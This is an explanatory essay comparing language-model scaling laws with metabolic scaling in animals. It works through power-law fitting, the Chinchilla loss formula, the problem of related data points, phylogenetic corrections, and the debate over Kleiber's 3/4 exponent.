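# Interpreting scaling relationships in AI: related samples, fitted curves and the limits of scaling laws

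## What a scaling relationship is and how one is fitted

A scaling relationship describes how one quantity changes with another over a wide range of sizes. Biologists call the study of how bodies and their workings change with size "allometry", and their standard example is how an animal's metabolic rate changes with its body mass. Physiologists measure the basal rate, which *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* defines as the minimum energy an animal expends to keep its metabolism working in surroundings that are neither too hot nor too cold. An elephant has a higher basal rate than a mouse, but not in proportion to its weight. Artificial intelligence researchers call their scaling relationships "scaling laws", and their standard example is the language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. Its prediction errors shrink as developers make the model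 larger, give it more text and use more computation to train it. The trend is regular enough that developers plan expensive training runs around it.

Both groups start from the same equation. For the animals it reads

Y = a·M^b

where Y is the metabolic rate, M is the body mass, and a and b are constants that the researcher estimates from data. An equation of this shape is a power law, and b is its exponent. The constant a sets the general level and changes with the units (watts or kilocalories, grams or kilograms). The exponent does not depend on the units, which is one reason why most of the argument is about b. The physiologist Max Kleiber put it at about 0.75 on the strength of 13 measurements, as Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, recounts. At that exponent an animal 100 times heavier than another uses 100^0.75, or about 32, times as much energy.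 Biologists still dispute the figure.

For language models the exponent is negative, because error falls as size grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured an exponent of about −0.05 for error against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the error by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, which is a cut of about 3.4%. The cut is the same from any starting point, because in a power law the same multiple of the input always produces the same percentage change in the outcome. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Halving the error would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase, if the trend held that far.

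### Drawing the line

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into

log Y = log a + b·log M

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. Hence the habit of plotting these relationships on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor and where a mouse and an elephant fit on one page. Fitting the relationship then means choosing a line. In ordinary least squares the researcher takes the vertical distance of each point from a candidate line, squares it, adds up the squares and keeps the line with the smallest total. The slope of that line is the estimated exponent.

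Taking logarithms also changes how much each error affects the fit. A four-tonne elephant weighs 200,000 times as much as a 20-gram mouse, and at Kleiber's exponent its metabolic rate is about 9,500 times the mouse's. On the original scale, a 5% error for the elephant is as large as the combined metabolic rate of about 470 mice, so the largest animals would almost entirely determine the fit. On the logarithmic scale, a 5% error counts the same for either animal. Biologists comparing species usually want this, but *Estimating the relationship between fitness and metabolic rate* recommends fitting the curve directly, without logarithms, when researchers need to know how far each individual departs from the rate expected at its mass.

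### The formula for language models

The outcome in the AI case is the loss, which is a model's average prediction error on text held out from its training, so lower is better. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability would give a loss of about 10.8.

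Size has three measures here. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the training compute. Anyone who knows two of them can work out the third, at least roughly, from

C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this shortcut against a detailed count for six model sizes and found the two within about 10% of each other. Even N involves a decision, though. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends came out cleaner without them; Hoffmann and colleagues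 counted them.

The usual formula is the one Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, and Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, still call it arguably the most popular choice:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of data, D. These two terms are power laws with exponents α and β, but the sum of all three terms is not a power law.

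Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.94. A model that always assigned a probability of about 14% to the right token would have the same loss. Doubling N would reduce the size penalty by a fifth but the total loss by less than 1%, since α affects only that term. The constants are one team's estimates, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partially reconstructed the underlying data in an attempt to replicate them.

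Because of E, the curve is not straight on logarithmic axes, and no simple recipe gives the best constants. A program has to start from many guesses, improve each one step by step, and keep the best result. Researchers also differ over what "best" means. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed loss. Hoffmann and colleagues worked with the logarithm of the loss and used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot pull the curve towards them. When they loosened that rule, the fit followed the small models too closely and predicted the larger ones badly. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in formula, training set-up and fitting method can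 lead to significantly different conclusions.

### Where the data points come from

Two plots can look identical and carry quite different evidence, depending on how their points came to exist.

In a training sweep, one team trains models at several sizes to fit a curve. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team picks the sizes, keeps the design and the dataset fixed, and measures every model in the same way. This is close to a laboratory experiment, because a team that varies N and D by design has good reason to credit them when the results differ. The control is imperfect because a model with more parameters normally has more and wider layers, so "size" bundles several changes together. Choshen and colleagues also report that training the same design again from a different random start can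 shift results by up to 3.5%. The result is also specific to one training recipe. Jacob Andreas, in MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, described the usual basis of a scaling law as "one model, or one model family, and one dataset, and one developer".

An observational fit uses models that other people have already trained and released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered 77 such models from 21 families. A family is a group of models, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B, that share a developer's design, data and training method and differ mainly in size. The researchers didn't have to pay for training, and their models spanned a much wider range of compute than any single family does. But because nobody assigned the sizes, larger models may also differ from smaller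 ones in other ways that affect performance. A developer who can afford to train a very large model may well have cleaner data and more experienced engineers, in which case some of the improvement that appears to come from size is due to them.

Biologists who compare species face the same problem. A mouse and an elephant differ in diet, body temperature and tens of millions of years of ancestry as well as in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. In *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling*, Griebeler and Werner (2016) therefore fitted 17 orders of mammals separately, with and without corrections for body temperature and shared evolutionary history. Ruan and colleagues similarly gave each model family its own slope and starting level against compute.

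A series of leading models over time takes the best model available at each date and plots its performance against the date, or against the compute used to train it. Each model is included because it beat the previous ones, and size, data and methods all improved together while developers learned from each other's work. A table of world records in running is a better guide to this kind of plot than the greenhouse or the comparison of species. The times fall steadily, but tracks and shoes improved and the number of runners grew over the same decades, and the table alone can't show how much each change contributed.

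### Summarising, predicting, explaining

How much this matters depends on the curve's purpose. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes three purposes that researchers often conflate: describing the data compactly, predicting new observations, and testing a causal explanation.

Using a fitted curve to summarize data requires the fewest assumptions. If the measurements are sound and the curve passes close to them, it is a fair short description of them, even if it doesn't hold for other data. Kleiber's slope, for example, would still describe his 13 data points if it held for no others. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* recommends this modest approach, treating allometric equations as reasonable but imperfect descriptions of general trends rather than as biological laws.

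Prediction also requires that the new case arise in the same way as the old ones, and that the curve keep its shape as far as the new case. Choshen and colleagues tested this on a collection of 485 models by fitting curves to the smaller members of a family and predicting the loss of the largest. The lowest error they could typically achieve was about 4%, which is close to the variation between repeated training runs and good enough for many design decisions. Moving between families was riskier, because all five constants in the formula often differ greatly from one family to the next. Using constants for model size from another study, the team predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter ones with an error below 1%. But the same method had an error of 37% when it predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model from 8.7-billion-parameter ones.

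To explain a change with a fitted curve, a researcher has to assume that size itself causes the change, rather than something correlated with size, and that the formula reflects the process at work. In biology, different proposed mechanisms imply different exponents. If heat loss through the body's surface sets the metabolic rate, for example, b should be 2/3, not 3/4. The AI formula has less theory behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues derived its form by splitting the error into parts, and results for very simple two-layer networks led them to expect an α of about 1/2, but the fitted value was 0.34. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits significantly worse than other methods. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) says that no earlier theory could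 predict the exponents of any modern language model. It offers a first such theory for the case where data is the bottleneck, which derives the exponent from two statistical properties of the text and matched the paper's measurements on two datasets. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the lack of theory as less of a problem, because Kepler's and Boyle's laws were also found before anyone could explain them.

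The three are ordered by their assumptions, not by merit, and Shmueli does not rank them. She shows that a wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one, because the correct one may have more constants than a small dataset can estimate reliably. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the model captures the mechanism.

For all three purposes, a reader needs to know how many independent observations lie behind the curve and whether it is the right curve. Close relatives partly repeat each other, so six hundred species or a hundred language models may amount to far fewer independent observations. Kleiber's 13 points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, but when Painter examined collections of 391 and 619 species, the line bent upwards. On a set of artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit.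 At 300 times the range of the data, the compute they implied for reaching the same loss differed by a factor of about 75.

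## Why related data points carry less information

Suppose two species split long ago, and one is now heavier than the other in both body and brain. Two points always lie on a straight line, so this pair can't show whether body and brain weight are correlated in general. Now suppose each species gives rise to 100 daughter species, all nearly identical to their parent. A plot of the 200 descendants has one tight cloud at the lower left and another at the upper right, and an ordinary regression shows an overwhelming correlation. But the plot still contains only two independent observations, because the daughters differ so little from their parents.

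The example comes from Felsenstein (1985), *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, which persuaded biologists to take the problem seriously. The mistake is a case of pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as independent evidence. Felsenstein also rejected two simple fixes. Choosing species at random doesn't help, because someone who draws 50 of the 200 is still unknowingly drawing from two species. Using a test based only on the ranks of the measurements doesn't help either. He simulated a less extreme case, with 40 species in two groups of 20 moderately close relatives. Neither group showed a trend by itself, yet ordinary regression across all 40 gave a statistically significant slope, and a rank correlation only narrowly missed significance. He calculated that the 40 points were equivalent to "more nearly 3" independent ones.

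Linguists call this difficulty Galton's problem. Languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, and the correlation looks very strong in a worldwide sample. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) shows that when separate trend lines are drawn for the large regions of the world, the trends are weak and some slope the other way. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas, so most of the worldwide correlation comes from differences between a handful of regions. That doesn't refute the link, as Jäger notes, but a handful of regions supports it much less than hundreds of independent languages would.

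### Counting the effective observations

How much weaker depends on how alike the relatives are and on what the researcher wants to estimate. The easiest case is a mean. Suppose that n data points fall into groups of m, that every point has variance σ², and that any two members of a group have correlation ρ. The variance of the overall mean is then

σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part is the usual formula for independent data. The bracket, which statisticians call the design effect, arises because each point shares part of its deviation with the m − 1 others in its group, and averaging the group doesn't cancel the shared part. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean with the same precision.

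With 60 points in 6 groups of 10 and a within-group correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the effective sample size is 60/8.2, or about 7. Measuring more members of the same groups barely increases it. Even with 1,000 members in each group, the 6,000 points would be worth only about 7.5 independent observations. Adding six new groups of 10 would double the effective sample size. In Felsenstein's example of the 200 daughters, ρ is practically 1, so the design effect is about 100 and the effective sample size is about 2, the number of ancestors.

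Real data usually fall between the extremes. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) applied a diversity index from ecology to families of related proteins, the kind of data used to train biological AI models. It found that the effective number of sequences averaged about 41% of the actual number.

A scaling exponent is a slope, though, and a slope can fare much better than a mean. Cameron and Miller (2025), in *Spatially Correlated Data*, express the variance of a regression slope in grouped data as a multiple of the variance that the ordinary formula gives. For groups of equal size the multiple is

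1 + (m − 1)·ρx·ρe

where ρx is the correlation in size between members of the same group, and ρe is the correlation between their errors, meaning their vertical distances from the true line. The penalty depends on the product. If relatives share errors but differ widely in size, ρx is small and little harm follows. If every member of a group has the same size, ρx is 1 and the full design effect returns. Method Atlas, an online guide to research methods, gives the matching correction for the standard error in that case, √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With the numbers above it is √8.2, so a naive standard error would be too small by a factor of almost three.

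Suppose all the members of one group lie 20% above the general line. If they range from very small to very large, the excess raises the whole row of points without changing its slope. If they are all large, the excess raises only the right-hand end of the plot and makes the fitted line steeper.

The table works this out for the same 60 points, with ρe = 0.8 throughout.

| How size varies | ρx | Effective observations, ordinary regression | Effective observations, with a level for each group |
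|---|---|---|---|
| Every group covers the same sizes | −0.11 | 300 | 300 |
| Mostly within groups | 0.1 | 35 | 244 |
| About equally within and between groups | 0.5 | 13 | 139 |
| Mostly between groups | 0.9 | 8 | 34 |
| Only between groups | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The last column comes from a better method than ordinary regression. It allows each group its own level:

y = a + u + b·x + e

Here a and b are the common intercept and slope, e is the error of the individual point, and u is how far the whole group sits above or below the common line. Statisticians call u a random intercept when they treat it as a draw from a common distribution. The estimate for a small group is then pulled towards the average, because a few points are weak evidence that the group is unusual. The model gives most weight to comparisons within groups, where u cancels out.

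This explains the figure of 300. When relatives share most of their error, the difference between two of them contains very little error, so 60 related points can estimate a slope as precisely as 300 unrelated ones with the same total scatter. Related data therefore carry less information about some questions and more about others. Experimenters use this when they compare twins or treat two halves of one field differently.

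### When each group has its own slope

The figures in the table assume that every group has the same slope. If slopes differ, each group counts as one observation of the average slope. A random slope allows for this by replacing b with b + w, where w is the group's difference from the average slope, again drawn from a common distribution.

Suppose the true slopes of the six groups vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if a researcher measured each group's slope perfectly, with a million points apiece, the standard error of the average slope would be 0.1/√6, or about 0.04. With only six groups, the 95% interval would extend roughly 0.1 in either direction, which is too wide to separate an exponent of 2/3 from one of 3/4, and only adding more groups would narrow it.

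Researchers can also leave the correlations out of the model and correct the standard errors afterwards, which economists call cluster-robust inference. The usual corrections rely on having many groups. Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that many applications have too few, so tests find effects too often and confidence intervals are too narrow. They add that this can happen even with many groups.

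### Independent contrasts by hand

Grouping treats all members of a family as equally close and members of different families as unrelated, but relatedness is a matter of degree. Dogs are closer to wolves than to cats, and closer to cats than to kangaroos. Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts uses the whole phylogeny (the tree of descent, with the length of every branch) to turn data from related species into statistically independent comparisons.

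Felsenstein's method needs a model of how traits change. He used Brownian motion, a random walk in which a trait takes many tiny steps, up as often as down. The variance of the total change along a branch is then proportional to the branch's length, and changes on different branches are independent. The difference between two sister species therefore reflects only what has happened since they separated, because everything they inherited from their common ancestor cancels out.

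Felsenstein's paper has no worked numerical example. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, still regret this, because some early computer programs got the calculation wrong and two formulas beneath his table contained misprints. In a small invented example, species A and B are sisters, and so are C and D. Each species is 2 units of branch length from its pair's common ancestor, and each pair's ancestor is 7 units from the common ancestor of all four.

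| Species | Log of body mass, x | Log of the outcome, y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 6 |

For the sister species A and B, B minus A gives 2 for x and 1 for y. Dividing both differences by the square root of the summed branch lengths, √(2 + 2) = 2, gives standardised contrasts of 1 for x and 0.5 for y. This division adjusts for time, since species that have been apart for longer have had more time to drift apart by chance. D minus C happens to give the same figures.

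Next, remove the two sisters and put their ancestor in their place. Its estimated trait value is the average of the two, weighted so that the species on the shorter branch counts for more:

ancestral value = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the branch lengths. All the tip branches are equal here, so this is the plain average. The ancestor of A and B gets x = 2 and y = 1.5, and the ancestor of C and D gets x = 6 and y = 5.5.

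Those ancestors' values are estimated rather than observed, so they contain errors. Felsenstein showed that such an error is statistically the same as extra evolution on the branch leading to the ancestor, so the method adds v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) to that branch. Here that adds 4/4 = 1, and each of the deeper branches grows from 7 to 8. The two ancestors, now treated as sisters, differ by 4 in both x and y, and dividing by √(8 + 8) = 4 gives a contrast of 1 for each.

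The four species have become three contrasts (n species always give n − 1), and a line fitted to these three gives the slope. It has to pass through the origin. Whether one subtracts A from B or B from A is arbitrary, and reversing the subtraction flips the signs of both coordinates, which would move a line with a free intercept but leaves a line through the origin where it was. The slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared x values:

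(1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 2/3

An ordinary regression on the four species gives a slope of 0.90, with a correlation of 0.98 and a 95% interval from 0.29 to 1.51. The contrasts give a slope of 0.67, about a quarter lower, with an interval from −0.05 to 1.38. Because this interval includes zero, the slope is no longer clearly positive. The estimates differ because the two methods weight the same comparisons differently. The slope is 0.5 within each pair of sister species and 1 between the two pairs. Ordinary regression gives 80% of the weight to the wide gap between the pairs, although that gap is a single comparison, while the contrasts give it a third.

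Garland, Harvey and Ives point out in *Procedures for the Analysis of Comparative Data Using Phylogenetically Independent Contrasts* that the method can be used even when some branchings in the tree are unresolved, with several species branching from the same node.

### Phylogenetic least squares

Most biologists now reach the same answer by a different route. Instead of transforming the data, they keep the species as they are and tell the regression how strongly to expect the errors of any two species to go together. The regression equation is the ordinary one, y = a + b·x + e, but the errors now have a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each species. Under Brownian motion the entry for two species is the length of the path they shared before they split, and the entry for a species with itself is its whole path from the root. For the four species above, the matrix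 is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

Ordinary least squares treats every off-diagonal cell of the matrix as zero. Phylogenetic generalised least squares uses the matrix as it stands, and finds the line that minimises eᵀV⁻¹e, where e is the list of errors and V is the matrix. The inverse of V makes similar errors in two relatives count partly as the same error. For the four species the slope is again exactly 2/3, and under Brownian motion this method always gives the same slope as independent contrasts. The correlation between sisters is 7/9, so the design effect for estimating a mean is 1 + 7/9, and the four species are worth 4/(1 + 7/9), or 2.25 observations.

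Relatives may resemble each other less than Brownian motion implies, perhaps because the trait changes quickly or the measurements are noisy. To adjust the correction for this, the biologist Mark Pagel proposed multiplying all the matrix's off-diagonal entries by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 ancestry has no effect and the method is ordinary regression, while λ = 1 gives full Brownian motion. In the example, the slope is 0.90 at λ = 0, 0.82 at λ = 0.5 and 0.67 at λ = 1. Researchers normally estimate λ and the slope together by finding the values that make the observed data most probable, but four species are far too few for that.

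*Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, a textbook chapter, shows that the random intercept is a special case of this scheme. It takes 24 simulated measurements in four groups of six and draws them as a tree in which each group's measurements split from a single branch. A random-intercept model and a phylogenetic regression with λ gave the same log-likelihood (−28.91) and the same variance between groups (1.28), because they are the same model written in two ways. An analyst who sorts data points into families is therefore already using a tree with one level of branching.

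### A real case: feathers and arms

In *Scaling of Avian Primary Feather Length* (2011), Nudds, Kaiser and Dyke analyzed the same birds with and without the correction. They used spread wings from a museum in British Columbia, from 34 species ranging from warblers to a great blue heron, and compared the length of the longest flight feather with the total length of the arm bones. A slope of 1 on logarithmic axes would mean that feather length is proportional to arm length. Nudds had predicted a slope of 0.86 from earlier measurements of wingspan.

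| Analysis | Data points | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species treated as independent | 34 | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Contrasts, Livezey and Zusi's tree | 24 | 0.82 | 0.68–0.96 |
| Contrasts, Sibley and Ahlquist's tree | 21 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.93 |

Correcting for relatedness hardly changes the slope. All three analyses put it significantly below 1, so a bird with longer arms does have relatively shorter feathers. But the correction doubles the width of the interval, roughly as discarding three-quarters of a set of independent species would. Nudds and colleagues describe all three results as compatible with the predicted 0.86, but the uncorrected interval stops just short of it, at 0.85. With either tree, the prediction falls well inside the interval.

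The test is limited by uncertainty about branch lengths, which were disputed for one tree and unavailable for the other. The researchers therefore assumed a punctuated model, in which change comes in bursts when species split and the time between splits doesn't matter. They defended this assumption by using two trees that group the birds differently, reasoning that changing the tree should affect the result more than changing the branch lengths on the same tree. The slopes were 0.79 and 0.82, which is fair evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of tree or branch lengths.

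### Where the correction goes wrong

Huey and colleagues explain that ordinary regression assumes independent residuals (the distances of the points from the line). Many researchers instead decide whether they need a correction by checking whether relatives have similar trait values, which is the wrong check. Close relatives nearly always have similar body sizes, but if they scatter independently around the line, ρe is zero, the multiple 1 + (m − 1)·ρx·ρe is 1, and ordinary regression gives the right standard error. Estimating λ in the regression, rather than for each trait separately, handles this automatically.

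Estimating the dependence from the data doesn't always work well, because researchers can't observe the true errors and have only the residuals from a fitted line. In Felsenstein's example of two tight clusters, the line runs through the centre of both, so the residuals look perfectly independent however strong the real dependence is. With a handful of groups the problem is milder, but researchers still can't reliably tell from the data how much correction is needed.

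The tree may also be wrong. Felsenstein admitted that nobody knows a phylogeny without error, and in 1985 detailed ones were scarce. Reviewers called the paper "rather nihilistic" because its method required information that hardly anyone had. His only fallback, suggested by a student, was to compare pairs of related species, such as two seals or two whales, whose lines of descent don't overlap with those of other pairs. The differences within pairs are independent even if the rest of the tree is unknown, but the method discards at least half of the data. Cheap DNA sequencing has since made good trees much easier to get, but *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* warns that the more branchings are wrong in a tree, the more the false positives of an uncorrected analysis return.

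Sequencing has helped less with choosing a model of trait evolution. A genome contains a vast number of positions that researchers can treat as repeated trials of the same process, whereas a species has only one body size. Huey and colleagues conclude that choosing the right model of trait change is fundamentally harder than working out the tree, and that most researchers assume Brownian motion. The main alternative is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, in which a trait changes randomly but is pulled back towards a preferred value, so that old resemblances fade. Even with simulated data, researchers often cannot tell the models apart. When *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* simulated data for 100 species with λ set to 0.5, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model fitted better than the λ model in 7% of the datasets. The λ model fitted better in 16% of the datasets simulated under an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

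Felsenstein also worried that the slope between two traits, and so the exponent, often seems to change with taxonomic level, with closely related species following one slope and distant groups another. In the four-species example, the slope is 0.5 within the pairs and 1 between them. If these are two real relationships, 2/3 is an average that describes neither, and a researcher would do better to report both slopes.

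The correction's most awkward failure is that the effect of a single ancient event can remain after it. Felsenstein's own picture of two clusters suggests this problem, and Uyeda and colleagues pressed it in 2018. Imagine 40 species in two groups of 20, which give 39 contrasts. In the 38 contrasts within groups, the two traits are unrelated and each standardised contrast has a typical size of 1. But an event long ago on one of the two deepest branches changed both traits drastically, so the contrast between the groups is 10 for both. The slope through the origin is then 100/(38 + 100), or 0.72, with a standard error of 0.11. That is more than six standard errors from zero, although all of the evidence for the slope comes from one event.

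The formula for the standard error makes no allowance for this because it assumes Brownian motion, under which a contrast ten times the normal size practically never happens. Plotting the contrasts makes such an outlier easy to see, and dropping it in the imaginary case takes the slope to zero. Huey and colleagues recommend using contrasts to find these unrepeated events. They cite a study of carnivores in which polar bears and grizzlies differed so much in relative hind-limb length, for two species that separated so recently, that measurement error couldn't account for it. The change in one trait may well have caused the change in the other, but a plot can't establish that from a single event.

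### Does the correction remove real effects?

Some biologists objected to correcting for shared ancestry at all. An anonymous reviewer of Felsenstein's manuscript, whose report Huey and colleagues later published, argued that ancestry matters only if traits change slowly. Where an ecological variable depends on body mass more or less immediately, the reviewer wrote, the history of the species is irrelevant. The reviewer also noted that close relatives often live in the same kind of habitat, so an apparent effect of ancestry may be an effect of habitat. In 1995 Westoby and colleagues argued that correcting for ancestry therefore discards real ecological signal. If desert rodents resemble each other because they all live in deserts, a model that attributes the resemblance to their common ancestor removes the effect the ecologist wanted to measure.

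Felsenstein accepted part of this objection in his paper. He wrote that if traits respond almost at once to current conditions, species can be treated as independent without correction. He doubted that this happens often, and he asked researchers who rely on this assumption to say so openly. Later evidence mostly supports him, since Huey and colleagues report that the great majority of datasets show resemblance between relatives. Estimating λ also partly answers the objection, because λ drops towards zero when the residuals show no trace of ancestry. An ecologist who suspects that habitat is responsible can add habitat to the regression. If habitat does explain why relatives resemble each other, the residuals become independent and the correction has little effect.

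Habitat and ancestry may also coincide completely. Suppose that every desert species in the sample descends from one ancestor that moved into the desert. These species share the desert, but they also share whatever else was peculiar to that ancestor, and no statistical method can separate the effects of the two. The desert may be the cause, as the ecologist says, but the data contain only one move into it. A lineage that moved there separately would be more informative than another hundred descendants of the first. Even independent data points are not enough to identify a cause. *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation? (1994)* questions the claim that the newer comparative methods can separate the direct effects of natural selection from those of random drift, indirect selection or uncontrolled differences in environment.

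## Body size, metabolism and brains: what happened when biologists corrected for ancestry

Biologists had already argued for half a century about how metabolic rate scales with body mass when Felsenstein showed them how to correct for ancestry. The two main candidates for the exponent are 2/3, which comes from heat loss, and 3/4, which is Kleiber's figure. In 1839 Sarrus and Rameaux proposed that an animal's metabolic rate depends on the heat that escapes through its surface, and Rubner checked the idea on dogs in 1883, as *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* recounts. When an animal doubles in length without changing shape, its surface area grows fourfold and its mass M grows eightfold, so surface area is proportional to M^(2/3).

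The two exponents differ by only 1/12, but their predictions differ substantially when the animals' sizes are far apart. With an exponent of 2/3, a four-tonne elephant should use about 3,400 times as much energy as a 20-gram mouse. With 3/4, it should use about 9,500 times as much, so the predictions differ by a factor of about 2.8. For a 70-kilogram person and the same mouse, the factor is about 2. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001), Dodds, Rothman and Weitz pointed out that researchers in medicine, nutrition and ecology all rely on the 3/4 figure.

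### A theory for 3/4

Biologists had not agreed on an explanation for Kleiber's exponent when West, Brown and Enquist proposed theirs in 1997. They modelled the blood supply as a network that branches repeatedly until it reaches every part of the body. They assumed that capillaries, the last branches, are the same size in a mouse as in an elephant, and that evolution has minimised the energy the heart spends on pumping.

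Suppose each vessel splits into n smaller ones. To fill a three-dimensional body, the daughters must be shorter than the parent by a factor of n^(1/3). To keep pumping costs low, their combined cross-section must equal the parent's, so each has 1/n of it. A parent vessel therefore holds n^(1/3) × n = n^(4/3) times as much blood as one daughter. Following this up from the capillaries to the main artery, an animal with K capillaries has a main artery with K^(4/3) times the volume of one capillary. The largest vessels hold most of the blood, so total blood volume is also roughly proportional to K^(4/3). Blood volume is proportional to body mass, which gives

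M ∝ K^(4/3), and so K ∝ M^(3/4)

Each capillary delivers energy at the same rate, so metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, K, and hence to M^(3/4). The approximation about the largest vessels is less accurate for a shrew than for a horse, which is why the theory allows for deviations at small body masses.

Critics doubted the theory's assumptions more than its algebra. Dodds and colleagues reviewed this theory and several rivals, and concluded that all of them need assumptions too doubtful to justify rejecting an exponent of 2/3. In *Metabolic scaling*, Agutter and Wheatley (2004) found no proposed explanation they could accept without serious reservations, and thought it possible that no single model fits every case.

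Heat loss may still matter in mammals and birds, but it can't be the general explanation for how metabolic rate scales with body size. Cold-blooded animals don't burn energy to stay warm, so the heat escaping from their surface can't set their metabolic rate. Yet when Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, compared 174 cold-blooded species and corrected for ancestry, they got an exponent of 0.768, with a standard error of 0.023. The 95% interval includes 3/4, while 2/3 is well outside it.

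### What was in the classic data

Dodds and colleagues refitted the available datasets behind the 3/4 exponent. Kleiber's 13 species gave an exponent of 0.738. When they split the 13 at a body mass of 10 kilograms, the five smaller species gave 0.667 and the eight larger ones 0.754, although with so few species neither estimate is precise.

Samuel Brody's influential 1945 compilation listed 67 mammals, but Brody had calculated or adjusted 32 of the data points, most using previously fitted equations and a few to account for the animals' activity. The remaining 35 gave an exponent of 0.72. In 1960, Hemmingsen plotted 15 mammals, mostly from Brody's data, and drew a line with an exponent of 0.73 without fitting it, because Kleiber and Brody had already established that value. Later authors often cited Hemmingsen to support a universal 3/4 law. This is also pseudoreplication, at the level of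 studies, because the later support partly repeated the earlier result.

The larger collections gave lower exponents. The exponent was 0.666 for 398 bird species and 0.710 for 391 mammal species, with a 95% interval for mammals of 0.689 to 0.731, which excludes both 2/3 and 3/4. But for the 357 mammal species of up to 10 kilograms, it was 0.668. Adding the other 34 species, fewer than a tenth of the total, therefore raised the exponent halfway to Kleiber's 3/4.

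All these fits used ordinary regression and treated the species as independent. Dodds and colleagues made one rough check on ancestry by fitting the rodents, which were 179 of the 391 mammals, separately. They got an exponent of 0.681 for the rodents and 0.675 for the other small mammals, so the rodents alone don't explain the result below 10 kilograms. There is no similar reassurance about the large mammals, most of which come from a few lineages.

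The slope may really increase with size. Painter found the same upward bend in two collections and explained it by dividing the body into tissues. Muscle grows roughly in proportion to body mass, while the brain and the linings of the skin and gut grow more slowly. Adding power laws with different exponents produces a curve, because the term with the largest exponent makes up more of the total as size increases.

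In 2010 Kolokotrones, Savage, Deeds and Fontana argued in *Curvature in metabolic scaling* that the bend settles the old controversy, because a sample of small mammals will give an exponent of about 2/3 and a sample with more large ones about 3/4. They also concluded that the network theory needed modification. Griebeler and Werner were unimpressed by the evidence because adding the bend had raised R², the share of variation that the fit accounts for, only from 0.958 to 0.961. R² can't fall when a term is added, so it's a poor way to choose between a line and a curve.

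Though small, the rise would put the bend about seven standard errors from zero if the nearly 700 species were independent, which would be overwhelming evidence of a curve. If the species are closely related, the evidence could be much weaker. So whether mammals follow a line or a curve depends on the correction for ancestry.

### What the correction changed

White, Blackburn and Seymour published an analysis of mammals in 2009 that corrected for ancestry. An uncorrected analysis of the same data had put the exponent between 0.67 and 0.69, which seemed to support the heat-loss explanation. Most of the corrected exponents differed significantly from both 2/3 and 3/4, and they varied between lineages. The team concluded that no single exponent describes mammals.

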